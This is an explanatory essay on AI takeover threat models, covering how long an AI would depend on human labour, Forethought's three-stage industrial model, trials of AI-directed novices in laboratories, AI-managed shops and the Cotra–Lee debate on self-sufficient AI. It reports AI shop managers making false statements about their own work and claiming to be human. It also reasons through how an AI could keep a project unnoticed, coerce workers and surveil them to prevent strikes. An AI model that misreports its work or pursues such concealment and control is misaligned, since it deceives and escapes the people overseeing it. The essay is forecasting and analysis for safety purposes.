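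However, these are failures of current models, and the reply is about superintelligence. One defender of the scenario expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years. A sceptic in a similar debate thought that any technology able to replace most human supply chains would take at least a year of experiments in the real world. These estimates overlap. A day seems very hard to believe, since even a perfect design takes time to make. A year or several years is more plausible for an AI that has to start with today's laboratories, but the 2026 results are such weak evidence about superintelligence that the lower end could easily be wrong.

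### How long an AI would need its helpers

On one view, human helpers matter a great deal, because AI will be able to design things long before it can build them. Experiments need someone to prepare samples, repair instruments and notice when a freezer fails, so an AI without laboratory staff could not test its theories, however good they were.

On the other view, the period will be too short to matter much. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI can "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has something better. For example, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories, then use those factories for the next step. The page compares this to how humans started with no tools and eventually built an industrial civilisation. A superintelligence would start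 with that civilisation already in place.

On both views, the AI needs people at first. Most human infrastructure needs staff to run, so an AI that uses it relies on human labour even if it never hires anyone.

Human helpers could make a large difference to the takeover timeline even if the AI needs them only briefly. Suppose AI is capable enough to direct the research by 2030, but robots can't run a laboratory until 2036. If the research takes four years, an AI that uses human staff finishes in 2034 and one that waits for robots finishes in 2040. If it takes one year, the dates are 2031 and 2037. Human helpers bring the date forward by six years in both cases, assuming they work as fast as the robots would.

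A longer project makes the plan more likely to fail. If people had a 5% chance each month of discovering what the research was for, the AI would have a 54% chance of going unnoticed for one year, but only about 9% for four. The 5% is a guess, and the actual risk would depend on how suspicious the work looked. Onava's staff made and tested hundreds of AI-designed proteins as part of an ordinary research partnership. An AI system wouldn't have to hide work like that, as long as nobody worked out what it was for.

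## People working under AI direction: Forethought's model and the trials so far

Onava's staff knew how to make proteins, so they only needed to know which ones to make. An AI system that hired people because it had no robots might sometimes have to rely on untrained people for skilled work. Researchers and companies have begun to test this by giving novices AI advice in laboratories and putting AI models in charge of shops. So far, AI systems have got simple jobs done with some help, and the results for skilled work are mixed.

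### Why people come before robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI would transform physical industry in three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and AI systems tell them how. In the second, robots replace the people, and robot factories build more robot factories. The third stage is nanotechnology.

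AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs no new machines. A worker could wear a phone with a camera and microphone, letting an AI watch the job and give advice in real time. The AI could also use what it saw to improve how a whole factory runs, or keep track of hundreds of people on a complicated building project. An AI that can do a supervisor's or planner's job from a computer has most of the abilities this requires, and billions of people can already do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar think the change could happen quite quickly, although regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the speed.

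Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to run into a limit, because people can only work so efficiently. Robots that build robots don't have the same limit. They estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year at first, close to Binder's figure for a fully automated economy. As the technology improved, the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks. They base that estimate partly on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

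In this model, people are a temporary substitute for robots, but their work could still bring a takeover forward. Davidson and Hadshar point out that faster industrial growth would let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new factories and equipment.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. They multiply three factors:

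| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and US labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers switch to manual jobs |

Forethought multiplies the three gains, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and rounds the result to 10. It calls the piece a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of each gain.

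The estimated gain from more productive workers assumes that advice can make an average worker as good as the best. Advice probably can do this when the best workers know a better method, but it would help less when they are stronger or have had twenty years of practice. Pay is only a rough guide to skill, because it also depends on where people live and how unpleasant the job is.

The factor of three for better-run organisations looks too high. Top firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice wouldn't give other firms those machines. Top firms may also employ better workers, and the estimate already includes those workers' extra output.

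The doubling of the manual workforce has the least support. Davidson and Hadshar say only that it "could easily" happen. It is hard to imagine that many people taking up manual work until AI has replaced most office staff. The newcomers would also need tools. In a standard economic model in which labour accounts for 60% of output, doubling the workers without adding machines multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A listener who commented on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast about the same three stages, similarly said that in their experience tooling and supply chains had always held manufacturers back more than design had.

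If each gain were half as large as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, output would rise 4.5-fold (1.5 × 2 × 1.5). If office workers also stayed in their jobs, it would rise threefold. That would still be an enormous change for the world economy, but an AI system trying to set up a secret base or a laboratory wouldn't need the economy to grow at all, only perhaps a few hundred people to do their jobs properly. The important assumption for a takeover is the one behind the first factor, that ordinary people can do skilled work if an AI tells them how.

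### Errands on RentAHuman

Errands are the easiest jobs for an AI to give a person. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs such as collecting parcels, taking photographs and going to meetings. An agent can search for workers, book one and pay from its own digital wallet, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

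JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. Not all of these people are necessarily looking for work, and the article's author joined mostly out of curiosity.

There is much less evidence of AI agents offering jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job posts and found that only 99 (32.7%) had come through the channels that software uses. People presumably typed most of the others into the website. Even the 99 may not have been an AI's idea, because someone could have told an agent what to post. Futurism reported that within a week, people looking for remote work had filled the job board with advertisements for themselves. One of the real jobs offered $10 for a video of the worker's hand.

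Nobody seems to have published how many jobs people completed through RentAHuman. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to find work on the site soon after it opened and earned nothing. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, a less reliable source, describes a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants but didn't get done. The company has since moved towards larger projects. Its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists a laundromat with an AI manager and data collection for AI and robotics companies, but gives no results.

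RentAHuman therefore shows that many people don't mind having an AI as a client, but it shows very little about what AI clients can get done. If the parcel story is accurate, the difficulty wasn't finding somebody willing. An AI that needed a parcel moved could also book an ordinary courier company, which already deals with staff who don't turn up.

### Shops with an AI manager

Running a shop is a better test, because the AI has to keep people working for months. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs began in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed it. According to the model's instructions, which Anthropic published, people at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee.

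The people did their work, but the AI ran the shop badly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic tried again with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools, and new locations in New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business made a profit this time, although people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal mistakes.

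In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the staff greet customers and restock the shelves while Luna handles prices, stock and suppliers.

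Luna also made mistakes that a human manager probably wouldn't. SFist (2026) reported that it didn't tell applicants in their interviews that their only boss would be an AI, and that it didn't schedule anyone for the opening weekend. It then messaged its new employees and persuaded one to come in at the last minute. The OECD's incident record, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The record lists Luna as running on models from Anthropic and Google.

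Staff often fixed the AI's mistakes. At a café in Stockholm, an Andon Labs AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

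Common sense of this kind would be useful to an AI system planning a takeover, since its project wouldn't fail every time it made a silly mistake. But people who notice that the tomatoes are pointless may also notice other odd orders. Luna also may not supervise anyone closely. One of its employees told Pirate Wires that the boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that this was the easiest job he had ever had.

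People at Andon Labs also helped Luna set up the business by signing the lease and assisting with permits. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so the staff could rely on the company if the AI behaved badly. An AI system acting secretly would need this support from someone else, someone like the human owners of Karnofsky's AI headquarters.

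### Skilled work with an AI watching

Unlike stocking shelves, making a microscopic device in a cleanroom normally takes months or years of training. Lin, Zhang and colleagues at Harvard tried to shorten this with AI in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025). They gave novices goggles that filmed their work and displayed instructions over their view. Several AI agents worked out which step the person had reached, explained the next one and pointed out mistakes.

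In one test, novices operated a machine that etches patterns with charged gas. Those with the goggles were as productive as a typical experienced user, while those with only the manual often failed to finish the sequence. In another test, novices had to spread an even film over a wafer by spinning it. Those with the goggles hit the target thickness the first time, while those with the manual either made no continuous film or missed the target by a wide margin.

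This is the closest test so far of what Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, and the result supports them. But the manual was a weak baseline, since a newcomer would usually have a colleague to ask. The system could also pass on what experts knew only after they had been recorded doing the same procedures. An ordinary chatbot would have done worse. The Harvard system was 51% more accurate at following the steps than general models such as GPT-4o, which often lost track of which step the person was on.

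*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day biology procedure. Five could use the internet and a chatbot, OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. If the AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial can't show how well people would have done with only the AI's help.

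The researchers originally planned to use a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but it kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-only version was more reliable, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison with a robot dog in August 2025. Two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, had to make the robot fetch a ball, first with a handheld controller and then with software they wrote themselves. Anthropic reported that the team with Claude Opus 4.1 completed more tasks and was faster on average. Most of the difficulty was in the programming, so the result is weak evidence about manual skill. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later tested a newer model without the human team. Their test suggests that people may not stay useful for long in technical work that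 is mainly software.

### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were paid to work in a laboratory for eight weeks and complete a series of molecular biology tasks without a teacher. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

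Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to show whether AI helped. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better at nearly every intermediate step. AI may therefore have helped people get further, even though few of them finished.

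One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

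A second explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Much of what looked like clumsiness was therefore people carefully following a plan that couldn't work. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, about twice what it had seemed. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the rate for a typical novice with good advice could be lower.

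This matters for the timeline because AI advice improves much faster than people's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A trial with these models would probably show a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have run one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) lists hands-on trials with 8, 10 and 153 people, all using models from 2025 or earlier.

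According to a co-author writing for METR (2026), the Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The co-author recommends repeating trials like this about twice a year.

| Test | People doing the work | AI models | Outcome | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Andon Labs staff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lost money | Profitable with Sonnet 4 and 4.5 |
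| Andon Market | Two or three shop staff at first | Anthropic and Google models | Shop opened, with many management errors | No published comparison |
| Harvard cleanroom | Novices with goggles | Custom system built on 2025 models | Matched experienced users on set procedures | No known repeat |
| Los Alamos laboratory | 10 novices | OpenAI o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without | No known repeat |
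| Robot dog | Two teams of non-specialists | Claude Opus 4.1 | Team with AI did more, faster | Newer model tested without the team |
| Active Site laboratory | 153 novices | Mid-2025 leading models | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Advice checked on paper only |

The UK government's AI Security Institute has reached a less reassuring conclusion than Active Site. Its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings may not conflict, since a few of Active Site's novices also succeeded, some with AI and some without. The important question is how many more novices succeed because of AI.

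*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores to compare. But the models often did even better alone, so the novices were holding them back. In a laboratory, the AI can't take over when its human partner asks the wrong question.

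### Who asks the questions

In the Active Site trial, the novices with AI decided what to ask it, when to ask and whether to believe the answer, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work. A novice who doesn't recognize that something looks wrong has no reason to ask about it. In the arrangement Davidson and Hadshar describe, the AI would watch through a camera and point out mistakes when it saw them, as the Harvard system did. The trial therefore probably underestimates how well the same people could perform under an AI employer.

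In other ways the trial was easier than real life, because the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, with safety officers on hand. Despite hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, 25 of the 153 people left early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, an AI employer would have to plan for losing about one worker in six over two months.

How much instructions help seems to depend mostly on how the worker can tell that something has gone wrong. A courier with the wrong address finds out at the door. In the cleanroom, the steps were known in advance and a camera could capture most of what mattered, so an AI could catch the errors. Text instructions are least useful for the hardest work, where a person has to recognise from experience that a sample looks unhealthy or a machine sounds odd. Better models may help there only if they can detect and interpret the same signs.

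### Hiring skill instead of teaching it

Researchers test novices at laboratory work because they worry about a lone amateur with a chatbot. An AI system that could pay salaries could hire trained technicians instead, as employers with money usually do. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of laboratory robots, notes that AI can already plan experiments but that "execution still falls to a human operator". In most laboratories that operator has years of training.

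The low completion rate in the Active Site trial is therefore weaker evidence against human helpers than it looks. A more relevant trial would compare experienced staff managed by an AI with a team managed by a human. METR's article calls for trials with experts, though experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Hiring experienced people also has drawbacks for an AI system trying to keep its purpose secret. They are scarcer and harder to replace than novices, so losing one worker in six would disrupt the work much more. They are also much more likely to work out what the job is for.

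## How many people an AI population would still need: the Cotra and Lee debate

A secret laboratory might need a few dozen technicians, but AI systems that had taken over the world would need far more people to keep the power on and make replacement chips. If they needed only a few thousand, they could stay in power with the population of a small town, but if they needed tens of millions, much of the world economy would have to keep working for them.

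In a 2026 debate in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee roughly agreed on how many people today's AI systems depend on. But their estimates of when AI will be able to do without people altogether differed by about 40 years.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed forecasting self-sufficient AI because she thought the term "AGI" had become too vague. In Planned Obsolescence, she counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, factories, power plants and robots as well as its software.

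This test is very demanding. Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for resources that ran short and protection against dangers like geomagnetic storms.

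Passing the test depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if human engineers were still running it when they died, the power could fail before the AI had built the robots. Cotra expects such delays in adoption to be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since AI companies are already automating as much of their own work as they can.

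In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves. But she concedes that AI systems could take control before then, and that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need.

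### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A few months later, Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) replaced the single test with a scale. She asks how much an industry's output would fall if all the people working in it stopped. Throughout history the answer has been 100%, because machines such as tractors need people to run them. An industry reaches adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%, meaning that machines can just barely keep it going alone. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, because a human partner makes a computer play worse.

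Cotra applies the scale to AI research and AI production, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants and everything else AI systems run on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates for parity, which are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. The other dates in the table follow from the order in which she expects the milestones to occur.

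| Milestone | If the people stopped working | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall, but not to zero | By about 2028, perhaps already | By mid-2032 |
| Parity | Output would fall less than if the AIs stopped | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise | Within about a year of parity | After mid-2032 |

Adequacy in AI production is very close to self-sufficiency and can't come later than parity. Cotra's median of mid-2032 for parity therefore implies that she expects self-sufficient AI in about six years. That doesn't quite fit the "10-year 50% forecast" she defends in Asterisk, although both dates are far earlier than Lee's.

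She expects production to follow research quickly because automated research should yield AI systems that need much less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. The main remaining job would be to build enough machines and put AI in charge of them.

Redwood Research's medians are slightly later, at early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a broader milestone that covers both production and winning wars. The broader milestone is closer to what a takeover by force would require.

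The gap between the two dates roughly indicates how long AI systems would need human helpers, because in that period they could do most of the research but not most of the physical work. It is about two and a half years for Cotra and nearly four for Redwood Research. Both figures are probably too high, because when each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, the difference between two median dates is larger than the median wait between them. For example, Redwood Research's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are 3.5 years apart, but it expects a wait of about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

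In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AI better than any expert at remote work would probably arrive in the early 2030s and could use human physical labour to build robots for itself. Within a year or two, she said, it might control enough machines to run and repair chip factories and gather the raw materials.

These forecasts predate METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more research work that would take. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so she estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, making it *k* times as fast through work alone takes *k*² times as much work, or four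 to nine times as much here. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first.

She calculates that naively extrapolating that acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Such an acceleration would bring the research milestones forward more than the production ones, since a factory still takes months to build, so the period in which AI systems needed people could start sooner and last longer.

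### Why Lee expects it to take fifty years

Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He told Asterisk that he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. He has spent years reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and both took longer than he expected. Waymo's cars were handling 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, he said, but nobody could predict how long it would take to get to 99.99%.

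Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones. Repairs worry him more than manufacturing. Costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but a robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. A human body can work for decades and heals minor injuries such as a cut finger. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

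Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousands, so an AI that could control them well would have many to use. She also doesn't want to rely on robots alone. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological machines that can replicate themselves. This would skip most of the manufacturing Lee has in mind. Lee thinks a sufficiently smart AI would probably find something like this, but that it might take decades.

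Newer evidence supports Cotra on the software that controls robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks this software, and general language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the best system can now do 43% of the tasks reliably (in at least four out of five attempts). Three months earlier the figure was 25%, and a year before that it was 17%. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. Better robot hands can't explain these gains, because only the software changed places in the ranking.

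Playground sells evaluations of robot software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Its index also can't settle Lee's point about repairs, because a robot can pass a benchmark even if its elbow will fail a week later.

Some forecasts fall between theirs. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the economist Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, expects superintelligence in 2027.

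### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Forethought expects the same arrangement in ordinary industry, but with the AI as employer rather than ruler.

Lee agreed that this would be possible much sooner, although he thought it would take far more than a thousand people. He said an AI with "willing human bodies" could run a whole society and make all the high-level decisions. He thought this would be possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He didn't think people would put up with it, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

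Taking a decade off Lee's median would still leave the date around 2066, but his own assumptions allow a much earlier one. Cotra pointed to a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expected the shortage to be in bodies. If people supply the bodies, a society run by AI could be possible by about 2036, some forty years before his date for self-sufficiency, and the main constraint would be people's willingness to take part.

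Human helpers shorten takeover timelines most for the forecasters who are most sceptical about robots. Cotra expects capable robots to follow capable AI within a few years, so in that forecast people could save an AI at most those few years of waiting.

### Thousands or tens of millions

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agrees. They disagree about whether that number will ever fall to a few thousand without falling to zero.

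Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work, with people filling the gaps. In almost fully automated factories today, somebody still picks things up and puts them down, and she thinks the whole AI industry might end up like that. Lee says the gaps are too many and too far apart. People fell trees, climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fibres. If a machine jams at a mine in Chile, somebody there has to free it.

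As an invented example, suppose ten million people sustain the AI population and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 100,000 full-time jobs. If it is spread evenly over a million sites, each site needs about four hours of human work a week. If the sites were close together, one worker could look after ten of them, and 100,000 people would be enough. If they were too far apart to share workers, the AI population would need a million people. Remote-controlled machines could reduce that number, but Lee is surely right that automating 99% of the work would reduce the number of people needed by less than 99%.

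Lee also argued that if a civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, AI could use bad robots and keep repairing or replacing them, so it wouldn't need people at all. That would be a good reply to someone proposing a civilisation of a thousand workers, but it doesn't work as well against Cotra's version, in which millions of robots can't do certain tasks however often somebody repairs them.

Ten thousand technicians would also depend on farmers, doctors and the people who maintain the water supply. Unless the AI could count on the rest of the human economy to carry on as usual, it would need several times that many people in total.

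AI systems could hold power for a while with fewer people than self-sufficiency would require. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency includes growth, which requires mining and making chips. AI systems that had just taken over could postpone both and run on the chips they already had while they built robots. They would still need electricity and somebody to replace failed parts in the data centres. Nobody has published a count of the people this would take. Cotra wants researchers to record what people and machines do across the whole AI industry, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs.

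The total number of people AI needs may be rising. In *America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030*, Burleigh (2026) attributes much of the US demand for new energy workers to AI. This doesn't count heavily against Cotra, because the AI population is growing too. Li and Bye project that it could soon reach tens or hundreds of millions of agents, so the number of people per agent could fall steeply even as the total rose. A count like the one Cotra proposes would have to separate the total from the number per agent.

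It would also show which forecaster was closer to the truth long before the number reached zero. Falling from ten million people to ten thousand means halving about ten times. To do that by mid-2032, when Cotra expects parity in AI production, the number would have to halve every six or seven months, compared with every five years on a fifty-year schedule like Lee's. The decline might not be smooth, since Lee expects the last few per cent to be the hardest, but the two rates are so different that a few years of data should tell them apart.

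Cotra and Lee would also watch for different signs. Lee regards humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances rapidly but companies still build very few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that machines are working alongside people instead of replacing them. Large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra would accept any kind of automation, as long as it spread through the industry. She would also like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving.

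Cotra thinks it matters a great deal for takeover whether AI systems need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once they need only thousands, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. If AI systems needed 30 million people, about one person in 270 worldwide would have to work for them. If they needed 10,000, it would be one in 800,000, and almost any cause can attract that many supporters, though they would have to be the right people in the right places.

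### What the engineers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI systems that had read every textbook would be in the same position as the rest of humanity.

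Cotra gave two reasons to think AI systems could cope. Companies may already have trained AI on these jobs, because automating them would be profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at learning to pick up unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that manufacturers trying to build chip factories in the US keep running short of trained people. Lee wasn't sure how much automation would help with that. He suspected that factories had already automated most routine work and that they were short of expertise, which is the hardest thing to automate.

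His example is a strong argument against self-sufficiency in the near future, but a weaker one against takeover, because the engineers would still be there in a takeover. AI systems could keep employing them and learn the job by watching and questioning them.

Active Site's laboratory trial counts against the idea that anyone could do the work with an AI instructing them through an earpiece. AI advice produced no clear increase in the number of novices who finished the trial's tasks, and chip-making is at least as hard to learn. An AI that relied on chip factories would need particular engineers, so headcount alone can be misleading. Five thousand irreplaceable people might have more power over an AI than five million it could replace in a week.

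### Extinction needs robots, but control may not

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes AI systems ruling a world without people from AI systems ruling over people, which are often treated as the same outcome. Only the first requires machines that can run without people, since in the second the AI systems can force people to work for them.

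The post also describes a slower route to extinction that doesn't require superintelligence. An AI gains control of one country with human help, uses it to build a robot workforce, and only then attacks everyone else. The author thinks building the robots might take about a year. That seems optimistic, given that Denain and Rivière allow three years just to reach production of a few million humanoids a year. The author also expects the robot economy to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, which would be hard to hide.

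The same distinction applies to the RAND study that its lead author described in Scientific American. The team included AI's ability to carry on without people among its four requirements because it was asking about extinction. It would not have included that requirement if it had asked how AI could take control.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the RAND study focuses on the wrong moment. In its view, people will lose control first and probably never regain it. An AI in charge could then wait as long as it liked before killing anyone. Difficulties that look overwhelming for an AI attacking from hiding would matter much less for one that already governed. If this is right, a date for extinction is a poor guide to when people have to act, because they would have lost their chance years or decades earlier.

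AI systems would need robots if they wanted to survive human extinction, but according to the LessWrong post, an AI could kill everybody and itself without any. Most arguments for takeover assume that AI systems want to keep pursuing some goal, which gives them a reason to stay running. However, an AI that underestimated how much it depended on people might destroy both them and itself.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. No robot maker could produce millions of capable machines by then, so the AI systems would depend on people for nearly all physical work unless they very quickly invented a replacement for human labor.

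### Would people keep any leverage?

If AI systems need people, then people have real power because they can refuse to work. The LessWrong post points out that people can go without electricity but AI systems can't, and that AI systems would be vulnerable to attack for as long as they depended on a few data centres.

*KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive model published online, shows how dependence could restrain an AI. It tracks human industry *H*, machine industry *M* and the computing power *C* that the AI runs on, each as a fraction of its maximum. Human industry changes according to

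d*H*/d*t* = *rH*(1 − *H*) − *DH*

where *r* is how quickly people rebuild and *D* is how strongly the AI disrupts them. With a constant *D*, human industry settles at 1 − *D*/*r*. It collapses completely if the AI does damage faster than people can repair it.

The collapse then slows the AI down. In the model, the AI builds machine industry at a speed proportional to *C* × *S*, where *C* is its computing power and *S* is the support it gets from human and machine industry together. *C* gradually moves towards *S*, so if support halves, computing power eventually halves too, and the AI builds machines at a quarter of the earlier speed. An AI that attacks too soon can therefore lose its computers before it has replaced the people who maintained them.

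The model uses made-up quantities, so it can't predict which outcome is likely. But it does show that being needed gives people some protection, because the AI has a reason to leave human industry alone until machine industry is mature. The model includes a setting for this kind of patience. A patient AI would keep people at work and use what they made to build their replacements. It would not need to treat them well or let them make decisions.

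A strike would also be hard to organise. Hospitals, water pumps and food suppliers use the same power grid as data centres, so people who cut the power would be hurting themselves, and most city dwellers couldn't hold out for long. Every government has depended on the labour of its people, but some hated ones still lasted for decades because anyone who refused to work risked being punished alone. AI systems that could watch each worker through a camera might spot organisers more easily than any past government could. They might also not need to threaten many people if most earned a decent wage.

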